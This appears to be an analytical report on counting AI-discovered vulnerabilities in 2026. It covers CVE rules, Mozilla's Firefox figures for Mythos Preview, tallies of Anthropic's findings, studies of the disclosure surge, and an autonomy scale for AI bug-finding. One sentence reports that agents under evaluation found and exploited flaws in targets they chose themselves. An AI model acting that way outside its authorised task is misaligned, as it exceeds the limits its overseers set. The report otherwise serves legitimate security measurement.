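The new rules for issuing CVE IDs took effect on August 25. A finder no longer has to use the dispute process when a maintainer agrees that an undisclosed flaw is real but declines to assign it an ID. This could lead to more records for flaws that maintainers would have fixed without one. The rules also direct CNAs to coordinate with other suitable issuers before assigning an ID to a flaw that is already public, which should reduce accidental duplicates. There is also more detailed guidance on when an insecure default setting counts as a vulnerability.

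On April 15, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores and product lists to CVE records, stopped trying to analyse every record. NIST (2026), the agency that runs it, said its staff could not keep up with the growing number of records. They now give priority to certain groups, such as flaws in critical software, and no longer routinely score flaws that a CNA has already scored. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

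The change affects counts of serious vulnerabilities, because many newer records have only the issuer's severity score. If the share of AI-found flaws with a high rating changed after April, the cause could be a change in who rated them. Total counts aren't affected, because the NVD still lists every CVE record.

The number of records also depends on how fast people can process reports. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), the researcher Ben Edwards pointed out at a forum in July that AI discoveries must pass through human review and coordination before they become records. Daniel Larson of CISA described growing queues at the CNAs of last resort, which sometimes have to decide with incomplete technical information. The number of records could therefore stay flat while discoveries rise. The participants reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

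AI companies may also gain influence over how CVE records are assigned. CISA expects them to play a larger part in the CVE programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. The rules already allow organisations that research vulnerabilities to become CNAs, so an AI developer could in principle assign CVE IDs to some of the vulnerabilities it finds, though the software's maker would usually have the first chance to do so.

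### Firefox: 22, 271 and 3

On April 21, 2026, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that its team had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla said earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 "security-sensitive bugs" in Firefox 148. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) called the new total extraordinary. But Mozilla's (2026) security advisory for Firefox 150 listed only 41 CVE identifiers and credited three of them to Anthropic researchers using Claude.

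flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* (2026) criticized Mozilla's April count by comparing it with the February one. In February, Mozilla announced 22 vulnerabilities, and its advisory for Firefox 148 credited 22 identifiers to Anthropic. Anthropic had sent 112 reports, about five for each identifier. In April, Mozilla announced 90 vulnerabilities for each credited identifier. The blog suggested that Mozilla might have counted reports before triage, included harmless defects, or counted one mistake every time it appeared in the code. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* concluded that many of the 271 were probably of lower severity or did not qualify for a public identifier.

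In May, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explained the difference. Mozilla normally gives a vulnerability reported by an outsider its own identifier, but it groups vulnerabilities found by its own staff into a few "rollup" entries. Anthropic's researchers had found and reported the February flaws, but in April Mozilla's engineers ran the model themselves. Three rollup entries in the Firefox 150 advisory cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Those 316 bugs include the 271 and others that Mozilla's staff found through fuzzing, manual inspection or other models.

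The three identifiers credited to Claude are not part of the 271. Anthropic's researchers had reported those flaws a couple of months earlier, so the ratio of 90 to 1 compares two separate sets of discoveries.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 22 | Identifiers credited to Anthropic in the Firefox 148 advisory |
| 271 | Bugs that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150 |
| 316 | All bugs in the three grouped entries for Firefox 150 |
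| 41, later 43 | Identifiers in the Firefox 150 advisory |
| 3 | Identifiers in that advisory credited to Anthropic researchers using Claude |
| 11 | Entries crediting Claude in that day's five Mozilla advisories |

The 11 entries include repeats, because Mozilla's other products share code with Firefox and the same flaw can appear in several advisories. flyingpenguin thought the number of different flaws was close to three.

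flyingpenguin had considered the grouped entries as an explanation and rejected it, because they credited Mozilla's engineers and its fuzzing team but not Anthropic. This was a reasonable inference from the advisory, but Mozilla credits the people who reported a bug, and here those people were its own staff. Anyone who relied on the advisory alone would have had no way to tell that a model was involved.

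Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high (66%), 80 moderate and 11 low, which contradicts the suggestion that most were minor. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. A moderate rating means that the victim would also have to do something unusual and complicated. Mozilla reserves its critical rating for flaws that are publicly known or that attackers are already using, so the lack of critical ratings does not indicate how dangerous the 271 were.

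Mozilla usually bases a high rating on the type of crash, such as a memory error reported by AddressSanitizer, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone has shown how to exploit the flaw. Mozilla assumes that enough effort could turn any such error into an attack. This saves time and protects users, but some of the 180 flaws may be impossible to exploit. Most also wouldn't be enough on their own to take control of the browser, since Firefox runs web pages in restricted processes and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws.

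To support its account, Mozilla published 12 reports that it would normally have kept private for several months. They describe a 15-year-old bug, a 20-year-old bug and several ways to escape from the restricted processes. flyingpenguin had doubted that Claude was finding such escapes, because none of the credited identifiers was for one. The 12 reports are good evidence that Mozilla's AI system could find escapes, but not of how common escapes are among the 271. Mozilla described its selection as somewhat arbitrary, and the selected reports came from work with several models.

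Mozilla followed its normal practice in grouping the bugs, but the CVE rules recommend giving each independently fixable flaw its own identifier. The recommendation is not binding, and Mozilla points out that some browser makers assign no identifiers to bugs they find internally. If Anthropic had run the same search and sent in the results, the 271 bugs could have received close to 271 identifiers.

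flyingpenguin's objection that the 22 and the 271 can't measure the same thing therefore goes too far. Both are counts of bugs that Mozilla considered relevant to security, although Mozilla recorded them differently. But the twelvefold increase doesn't measure the improvement in the model alone. Anthropic's researchers had searched for two weeks in the first case. For the second, Mozilla had built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system and tuned it with Opus 4.6, which had already found many more flaws. Mozilla credits both the better models and its own better techniques.

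For Firefox, Mozilla's count of fixed security bugs is more informative than the number of CVE identifiers. Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April total includes the 271 from Mythos Preview, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 others that Mozilla found. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases. The model therefore found roughly 308 of the 423, or 73%.

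### Two tallies of Anthropic's discoveries

Anthropic's dashboard and VulnCheck both count CVE records resulting from Anthropic's discoveries. On November 2, the dashboard showed 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. A week later, VulnCheck had counted 442 CVE records.

Garrity compared VulnCheck's total of 442 with the 217 fixed entries in Anthropic's ledger and wrote that he had tracked more than twice as many vulnerabilities as Anthropic had disclosed. But the 217 counts fixed findings, not CVE records. The comparable count of CVE records is 230, and VulnCheck's total is still nearly twice as large.

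The two counts probably differ mainly because they cover different findings. The dashboard counts identifiers only for findings in the ledger, which come from Anthropic's own search of open-source software. Garrity tries to count every public CVE record that he can attribute to Anthropic. He started with CVE records and GitHub advisories, added changes to the Linux kernel and entries from the ledger, and reads advisories by hand to catch records that an automatic search would miss. His method would include the 22 Firefox identifiers from February, and may have added many more from the Linux kernel project, which assigns CVE identifiers liberally.

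Even if VulnCheck's 442 records included every record in Anthropic's total, 212 would have to come from elsewhere. The real number is probably higher, because Anthropic counts identifiers before they become public, while Garrity can count only public records.

Readers still cannot check much of Anthropic's total, because the dashboard names 95 of the 230 CVE records and 63 of the 503 advisories. These 158 identifiers cover only 98 different findings, mainly because most of the named advisories describe flaws that also have a CVE record.

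The same ratio may not apply to the identifiers that Anthropic hasn't named, because far more of them are advisories. The 733 identifiers could represent about 500 findings if nearly every CVE record duplicates an advisory, or about 700 if few do. Some of the unnamed advisories may also be drafts that maintainers haven't accepted. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to create an advisory, but its total doesn't separate drafts from accepted advisories.

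Neither tally is a good measure of everything Anthropic's models have found. The dashboard's named records omit the 271 Firefox bugs because Mozilla ran the search that found them. VulnCheck probably omits them too, since the grouped entries don't mention Anthropic. Even if Garrity included those entries, they would add only three to his total.

### Counting AI-found CVEs across companies

Several groups try to count AI-found vulnerabilities from every developer. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) describes one such effort, the Berkeley Vulnerability Initiative's Agentic Vulnerability Coverage Map, which keeps a daily count of CVE records attributed to AI agents. The map also tracks which types of vulnerability the agents are finding more or less often, so it can help answer questions that a single company's list can't, such as whether agents are shifting from finding memory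 errors to finding login and permission flaws.

VulnCheck combined Garrity's Anthropic list with the Berkeley data for its report on the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The Next Web reported that the two sources together listed 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery.

*The AI Vulnerability Storm*, an undated page by the software security company Sonatype, gives a far lower count of 60 to 65 public CVEs for which the vendor credited AI in the advisory or the record. By July, AISLE alone was claiming 287. Sonatype's figure may be lower partly because of the page's date, but the definition matters too. Sonatype also estimated that there were about 53 undisclosed AI discoveries for every public one. It divided the companies' own claims by the number of CVEs that vendors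 had credited to AI, so the ratio reflects different standards of evidence as well as delays in disclosure.

All these efforts rely heavily on credits, which are optional in a CVE record. The rules forbid naming people, organisations or tools in the main description, but a CNA may name them in a separate field or in its own advisory. Credits often name a person or an employer rather than the tool they used.

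Credits in the Firefox advisories don't always show that a model helped find a flaw. Anthropic lists CVE-2026-6772, a flaw in the encryption library that Firefox uses, among its models' findings. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 150 but credited it to a reporter called "sseehra", without mentioning Claude. At least four identifiers in that advisory therefore came from Anthropic's programmes, not three. Mozilla's May advisory for Firefox 150.0.3 (Mozilla, 2026) credits another flaw to "OpenAI Preparedness" and a named person. This is probably the flaw that OpenAI staff found with GPT-5.5 shortly before the Pwn2Own contest, but a reader couldn't tell from the advisory that a model was involved.

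Because of these gaps, lists of AI-credited records probably give too much weight to companies that publicise their discoveries, and too little to individual researchers and to maintainers who scan their own code. A company that sells a bug-finding system has good reason to ask for credit, while a researcher who used an ordinary chatbot may prefer not to say so, especially since some maintainers reject AI-written reports. The gaps may also skew the types of vulnerability listed. Mozilla describes the bugs in its three grouped entries as memory errors, so a list that leaves out those entries would understate how many memory errors AI is finding.

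Counting every CVE record that names an AI system as an AI discovery could also overstate the system's role, because a person may have found the flaw with only minor help from the system.

### When a CVE count is a fair measure

A CVE count is a fair measure of change if the same organisation issued all the records, its rules stayed the same, and the flaws reached it in the same way. A small change in the rules matters less if it would push the count in the opposite direction to the trend. For example, during 2026 curl's maintainers became less willing to call far-fetched problems vulnerabilities, so looser standards can't explain the large number they confirmed that year.

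When two AI models are compared by the CVE records of vulnerabilities they found, each model's records need the same amount of time to appear. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), an interactive explorer of CVE data, dates records by when they became public, not by when the vulnerabilities were discovered. Disclosure deadlines delay many records, so counting only those published so far would favour the older model.

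Even a consistent count can mislead if the amount of searching changes. Mozilla credited Anthropic's researchers with 22 identifiers in Firefox 148 and three in Firefox 150. The issuer was the same, the releases were about two months apart, and all 25 flaws came from outside reports. But Mozilla had taken over most of the search by the second release, so the fall from 22 to three isn't evidence that Claude had become much worse at finding flaws in Firefox.

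CVE counts are a poor way to rank AI developers. A developer can increase its count without improving its model by searching projects that assign a CVE to almost every fix, and by reporting the flaws itself. If it instead gives the model to the maintainers, they can find and fix flaws in their own code without an outside report. This is probably better for users, but the developer may get credit for few or none of the resulting CVE records.

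## What population-wide records show

CVE counts are a poor way to rank AI developers, but a count of every published record can show whether people are reporting more vulnerabilities overall, and it doesn't depend on what developers choose to announce. Two studies from November 2026 use the records this way. Lbath and colleagues tracked how the records changed over the past decade. Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* compared companies that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with companies that had none.

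### The surge in 2026

Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The increase occurred in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest issuers.

Changes in how organisations issue identifiers may explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it. Six issuers account for two thirds of the increase. One of them, the Linux kernel project, assigns identifiers liberally, but it already did so before 2026. The CVE Program's new rules took effect only in late August, months after several large companies had begun to publish far more records.

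Software makers contributed most to the surge. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software as a year earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, that number had never grown more than 1.3-fold in a year. Records from third parties, such as bug bounty companies, rose 1.6-fold. Vendors have always been able to read their own code, so Lbath and colleagues suggest that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far.

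Microsoft's monthly security updates fit this pattern. The company fixed 1,411 vulnerabilities in October 2026, compared with just over 1,100 in all of 2025 (Muncaster, 2026, *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs*). Microsoft attributes the volume to language models (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*).

Even these totals depend on who counts. For November, Krebs (2026) reports 1,093 fixes in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, while Muncaster (2026) reports 1,235 in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*. Both figures are below October's, despite the claim of a record in Muncaster's headline.

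Patch volumes are good evidence that something changed inside Microsoft, but they measure repair as well as discovery. One of Krebs's readers suggested that the October increase might just reflect more people working through a backlog of known flaws. If so, fixes could keep rising after discoveries had levelled off.

### How a small AI-credited share fits a large surge

The number of records naming an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 between January and October 2026. These made up only 2.4 to 2.8% of all records in each quarter of 2026. Taken at face value, that share would mean AI had little to do with the surge.

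The share of records that credit AI is a lower bound on the share of flaws AI found, mainly because most records don't say how the flaw was found. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and many of those don't name the tool. A vendor that finds a flaw in its own code has no outside finder to credit. One record can also cover many flaws, as Mozilla's grouped Firefox entries did.

Other errors could make the count too high. Lbath and colleagues included records that name the operator of an AI system, and the operator's staff may have found some of those flaws with little help from AI. But these errors can affect only the 2,290 records counted, while missing credits could affect tens of thousands.

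The AI-named share is the product of two numbers:

AI-named share = share of records that AI helped to find × share of those that name the AI

The published share of records that name AI doesn't show whether AI played a minor or a leading role in finding flaws. The share would be 2.5% if AI helped find 5% of the flaws and was named in half of the records for those flaws, but also if it helped find 50% and was named in one record in 20.

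For a rough idea of what a leading role for AI would require, suppose that without AI the number of records would have grown by 30%, to about 51,500. That leaves about 38,000 extra records. If AI had helped to find all of them, about one in 17 would have mentioned AI. Such a low rate is plausible if vendors found most of the extra flaws in their own code, but nobody has measured the rate.

It is harder to interpret why the share of records crediting AI stayed steady while the monthly total quadrupled. If AI was driving the surge and finders credited it as often as before, that share should have risen. The surge may have come increasingly from vendors, who seldom name their tools, or much of it may have had other causes, such as more people looking for flaws.

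### Older bugs and newer finders

Lbath and colleagues also measured how long each bug had been in the code, from the release that introduced it to its fix. From July to October 2026, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. The range covers four groups of software: the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other programs with dated releases.

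Most of the increase in old bugs reflects the overall rise in records. Their share of the bugs with a known age rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points, and age is known for most kernel records but just 2 to 3% of the others. Still, the increase makes it unlikely that the surge in records consists mainly of mistakes in new code. It also gives no sign yet that finders are running out of old bugs, though some practitioners expect them to once AI has searched existing software.

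From January to October 2026, CVE records credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, reaching 51%. AI tools would produce this reversal if they let less experienced people find real flaws, but the credits don't show how many newcomers used them.

### Firms with and without Mythos Preview

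Mosk tried to isolate the effect of one event, the launch of Project Glasswing in April 2026. The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed. Here is an example with invented numbers of vulnerabilities disclosed per month:

| | Before the launch | After the launch | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with access | 20 | 60 | 3 times |
| Firms without access | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |

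Disclosures tripled at the firms with access, from 20 to 60 a month, and rose by half at the firms without it. If the firms with access had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have reached 30 a month. Access therefore accounts only for the doubling from 30 to 60.

This reasoning holds only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the launch. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups grew at the same rate before the launch.

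Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms, including Anthropic, with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic's terms bar companies under Chinese or Russian control from using its models, so none of the comparison firms could join Glasswing later. Adding nine Russian firms made almost no difference, because they had ten recorded vulnerabilities in total in that period.

Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms increased their disclosures by an estimated 120% or so when small and large disclosers are weighted equally. A second estimate, which gives more weight to firms with many vulnerabilities, implies that disclosures roughly tripled. Microsoft and Google dominate any estimate weighted this way, since they published about two thirds of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities from June to September.

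Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities, those scored above the median for potential harm, rose to about two and a half times their expected level, so the additional flaws were not mainly trivial. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those that a crash or a crafted input can confirm. This is evidence that AI finds more than memory errors.

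The firms also don't seem to have been releasing old reports all at once. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days hardly changed. But as Mosk notes, a company may reserve an identifier only when its fix is ready, so a short wait doesn't prove that the discovery was recent.

Outside researchers seem to have responded by looking for flaws in other firms' code. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had received credit for a vulnerability in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than they would have if they had followed the trend of researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China, and they were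 as likely as before to report something in a given month. Mosk attributes the shift to the vendors' own teams now finding the flaws first.

The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence for the rise in disclosures. Part of the decline may have begun in 2025, before the launch. The decline is also relative, since outsiders as a group sent the Glasswing firms about three times as many valid reports as before. Most of that increase came from people who had no credits in 2024, so experienced researchers may have lost discoveries to newcomers as well as to the vendors.

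### Fixes and attacks

Public records so far show little sign that more discoveries are overwhelming the people who fix flaws or giving attackers more to work with. The median time to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative has stayed at three to four months since 2016, except in the latest quarter, when it was 148 days. That figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes. Mosk found that Glasswing vendors took no longer to fix flaws reported this way after they gained access, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

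Both measures leave out unfixed flaws, so a growing backlog would not affect them until vendors began to clear it. Such a backlog may well exist, since Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, while Mosk's estimate amounts to only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all severities.

Attackers don't seem to have become faster either. Lbath and colleagues found that flaws added to CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of their CVE record had a median delay of two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The 2026 figure covers records only through mid-July, before much of the surge. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record in 2026, compared with one or two days in earlier years.

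The security firm Mandiant measures the average time from a patch to the first observed attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, and to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, meaning that the first attack came, on average, before the patch. Lbath and colleagues point out that the fall to five days happened before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

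Mosk found that attackers exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication before the launch, and that this share then fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The share fell because the Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. In a separate comparison with large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change measurably. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The lower share therefore does not by itself show that the firms were finding flaws before attackers did.

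This dilution is almost automatic, because people often discover a flaw by noticing an attack that uses it, whereas a model that scans code mostly finds flaws that attackers aren't using. The same effect may help explain why attackers have exploited so few of the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's CVE records. A falling exploited share therefore isn't evidence of fewer attacks. Mosk's counts rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall.

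### How much of the rise came from Mythos Preview

The size of the effect varies with the comparison. The table converts Mosk's estimates to percentages, with approximate 95% ranges:

| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | 119% | 46% to 228% |
| Chinese firms, allowing Glasswing firms their own earlier trend | 99% | 32% to 199% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate effect from February 2026 | 63% | 3% to 158% |
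| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | 40% | −5% to 107% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% | −21% to 18% |

Anthropic did not choose the Glasswing firms at random. They are mostly large American technology companies, which might have expanded their use of AI in 2026 anyway. It is somewhat reassuring that the method finds no effect for the pretend launch, where there should be none. But this test can't rule out the influence of some other change in the spring of 2026.

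The comparison with other large firms addresses this concern more directly, and the effect there is much smaller. This is partly because the comparison covers only the first two months, when the gap with Chinese firms was also smaller. Mosk ended it in May because Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June. Some of the 26 firms may also have been among the 40 or so unnamed organisations that received access at the launch, which would hide part of the effect.

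Oracle, one of the 26, shows how hard it is to separate the groups. It was not a launch partner, but its monthly disclosures rose from 28 before the launch to 67 in April and May and 719 from June to September, more than any Glasswing firm's. Oracle may have gained access to Mythos Preview, or it may have used other models.

Chinese disclosure rules could distort the main comparison. Since 2021, vendors in China have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. The method compares growth, so a constant difference between countries doesn't matter, but tighter enforcement after April would make the Glasswing firms' growth look larger by comparison. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese vendors issued 62 identifiers a month for their own flaws after the launch, up from 46. However, VulDB, an independent issuer, issued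 172 identifiers for Chinese products in April and only 18 in July, before the number recovered in August. This drop probably exaggerated the effect of access in those months.

Other models released around the same time also complicate the estimate. Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after Glasswing began. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell to 63%. Monthly data can't separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of GPT-5.5. The main comparison therefore comes closer to measuring the advantage of using the best American models over the best Chinese ones than the effect of Mythos Preview alone.

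The credits also suggest that Mythos Preview was not the only cause of the increase. At the average Glasswing firm, flaws credited to internal teams rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is the best evidence that access to the model helped. But flaws credited to outsiders rose from 18 to 54, a larger absolute increase. Some outsiders may have worked for Anthropic or another partner, but most independent researchers had to use public models.

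Firms probably also put in more staff time once they had access. Anthropic gave Glasswing participants usage credits, and a company that joins such a programme is likely to assign engineers to it. Mosk has no data on working hours or computing budgets, so the estimate includes the effects of both the model and everything the firms did to use it.

The two studies are strong evidence that disclosures rose sharply in 2026, that software owners contributed most, and that firms with early access pulled ahead of Chinese firms from about March. They can't establish what Mythos Preview would find by itself, because even a perfectly matched comparison would measure what a company achieved with the model together with its own fuzzers and harnesses and the people who chose the targets, checked the reports and wrote the fixes.

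## Dividing credit between the AI and the people around it

When a developer announces that an AI system found a vulnerability, people have usually done part of the work, and their part varies a great deal. In Calif's *An AI audit of FreeBSD*, for example, AI wrote both the exploits and the accounts of the flaws, and the firm's staff checked that the exploits worked. A find can involve eight kinds of contribution, any of which may come from people, the AI or both:

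| Contribution | A documented example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Google's researchers chose SQLite for Big Sleep |
| Pointing to a file or a past flaw | Google's researchers gave Big Sleep past code changes, whereas Mythos Preview ranked a project's files itself |
| Building the harness | Mozilla's engineers built one on top of their fuzzing system |
| Prompting | Anthropic's researchers simply asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability |
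| Discarding bad results | Microsoft and GitHub staff helped cut thousands of raw MDASH findings to 99 reports |
| Proving the flaw | AI wrote Calif's exploits, and staff checked them |
| Judging severity | Claude rated its own findings, and outside firms rated them again |
| Writing the report | AI wrote Calif's accounts of the flaws |

Public accounts often leave it unclear how much of the credit belongs to the AI. Nobody has named the person who ran Mythos Preview on curl in May 2026. The scan's note on method, quoted in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes a "hand-driven analysis using LLM subagents". This could mean that a person steered the search, or only that the model read the code without conventional scanning tools. If a person did steer it, they share the credit for the one confirmed vulnerability and the blame for the many that the scan missed.

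### A scale based on the work left to people

Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems on a six-level scale modelled on the levels of driving automation. A system's level depends on what a human still has to do.

| Level | What the system does | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | Everything |
| A1 | Gives advice | Every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Planning and specifying the steps |
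| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task | Preparing each target, or helping when the system gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target | Choosing the target |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods | Nothing within the task |

The scale applies separately to finding flaws, validating them, writing patches and validating patches. A level on the scale describes the model and its harness as one system, so the work engineers do to build the harness doesn't lower the system's level.

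Each placement is qualified by three separate grades, for correctness, access and evidence. The correctness grade depends on the share of delivered results that hold up. It is "capable" if most do and "expert" if about nine in ten do, and there is a higher grade for expert results in code that people and fuzzers had examined for years. If most results are wrong, the autonomy level doesn't count. The access grade ranges from systems used only inside one organisation to models that anyone can download. The evidence grade distinguishes between a developer's unsupported report, a developer's report with checkable details, and independent confirmation.

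The main placements for finding vulnerabilities are:

| Date | Level and correctness | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | A2, capable | Models wrote test code for fuzzers |
| October 2024 | A3, capable | Agents found new flaws that received CVE identifiers |
| May 2025 | A3, expert | Maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of RepoAudit's reported bugs |
| June 2025 | A4, capable | Companies judged 72% of XBOW's closed reports genuine |
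| August 2025 | A4, expert | An agent for Android apps had 97% of its reported flaws confirmed |
| April 2026 | A4, capable, with a downloadable model | Chrome confirmed flaws found with Kimi K2.5 |
| May 2026 | A4, expert in audited code | Outside firms confirmed 90.6% of the Mythos Preview findings they assessed |
| October 2026 | A4, expert, with a downloadable model | 94.5% of reports made with DeepSeek V4 Pro held up |

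AI has therefore been finding vulnerabilities unattended since mid-2025, well before Mythos Preview. It began patching them unattended in October 2025, and its patches became as correct as experts' around September 2026. Lbath and colleagues also report that agents under evaluation have reached A5 by finding and exploiting flaws in targets they chose themselves.

AI agents running Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work of placing systems on this scale, and some of the systems they rated were Anthropic's own. Two of the human authors then reviewed every placement. In a first test, they agreed with the agents on the autonomy level in only 10 of 16 cases. After clarifying their rules, they agreed on 107 of the 119 placements they kept.

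The October 2026 placement is less certain than its 94.5% rate suggests. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model, on one unnamed codebase. The 94.5% was the best rate of the 24, so luck may have raised it. An earlier version of the same DeepSeek model had a rate of 73.7% in the same harness. The study used its own review process, rather than the software's maintainers, to determine which findings were real.

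### Whether checking the results counts as help

On this scale, having a person check the results afterwards doesn't lower a system's level. Lbath and colleagues reason that such checks are how anyone measures correctness. If checks lowered the level, a developer that tested its system carefully would have to rate it lower than a developer that tested nothing would. Human experts also have their reports checked, and nobody concludes that they needed help to find the flaws.

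The objection to this choice is that some checks also remove bad results. XBOW's staff reviewed its agent's reports before submitting them to HackerOne, so the 72% measures the agent and the staff together. If the staff had thrown out a third of the agent's findings, all of them wrong, only 48% of the original findings would have been right, which is below the threshold for a level to count. Lbath and colleagues disclose the review in an appendix and say that without this case they would date A4 from August 2025, so the choice moves the date by only two months.

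The published rate for Mythos Preview, 90.6%, covers every finding that the outside firms assessed, including those they rejected, so their work measured the model's accuracy without improving it. It is reasonable to ignore later checks when the rate includes the rejected findings, but otherwise the system gets credit for its reviewers' judgement.

### The model or the harness

Because the scale rates a model and its harness together, it can't show whether Anthropic's discoveries in April 2026 depended on Mythos Preview itself. Within days of the announcement, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that they mostly did not. He took two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code, and showed it to eight small or cheap models. The models had no tools and could not run the code.

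The first flaw, in FreeBSD, is a simple overflow. A function copies a credential into a 128-byte space that has only 96 bytes left, and the sender controls the credential's length. All eight models found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Finding the second flaw, the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, requires noticing that a comparison between two very distant numbers gives the wrong answer. One model recovered the whole chain of reasoning and another part of it. Fort concluded that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model".

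He also said the test's main limitation was that the models received the right function and often a hint, such as advice to consider numbers wrapping around. They would probably do worse searching a whole codebase.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the corrected FreeBSD code. Fort tested this by giving six models the corrected function three times each. Only one classified it as safe every time, and three never did. In the first test, most of the models had correctly calculated that 96 bytes were left, so they had not simply guessed. But a model that reports a vulnerability in both versions is of little use for deciding which function in a large program to examine.

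Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) replied that finding the right code is the hard part. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each of two flaws, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD, and ran each test eight times. No model fully explained either flaw in the 80 attempts. The models did much better when they saw only the faulty function. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the FreeBSD flaw in all 16 of their attempts, and Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus each explained the OpenBSD flaw in full once. After the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a Linux kernel flaw in 2025, noperator's *slice* had already listed how to choose which code to send to the model as a question for future work.

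In a second experiment, Fort tested whether cheap models could find flaws without being shown the faulty function. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that has a model write a security briefing on each file, look for bugs, and then re-examine its findings over several rounds. With it, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in the whole file in three out of three runs. In Semgrep's whole-file test, the same model found part of the flaw in two out of eight runs. This suggests that a harness can make a large difference. However, AISLE wrote its prompts after the flaw was public, and Semgrep gave full marks only if the flaw was the model's main finding. Fort doesn't report scanner results for the harder OpenBSD flaw.

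AISLE also ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. AISLE's staff reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one new bug. This is good evidence that a cheap model can find unknown bugs in a large codebase. But Fort doesn't say which models the coding assistants used, so a much stronger model may have done part of the sorting.

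An independent test suggests that sorting real flaws from false ones is harder than finding them. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two downloadable models. Both at first seemed to miss the known flaw. In repeated scans of the faulty file, one model found it 17 times out of 17, and the other model's checks kept it in 11 out of 14 attempts. The first model's full run had also produced 30 findings that the scanner marked as valid. Only one was a real defect, and it was not the one Anthropic had found. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach the code cut the 30 to five. It also kept the known flaw in all five trials when clearbluejar supplied it separately. Clearbluejar, who sells training in such methods, credits the harness for the improvement. The results also show that these models leave a lot of work for the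 harness or a person.

### A comparison on flaws that were not public

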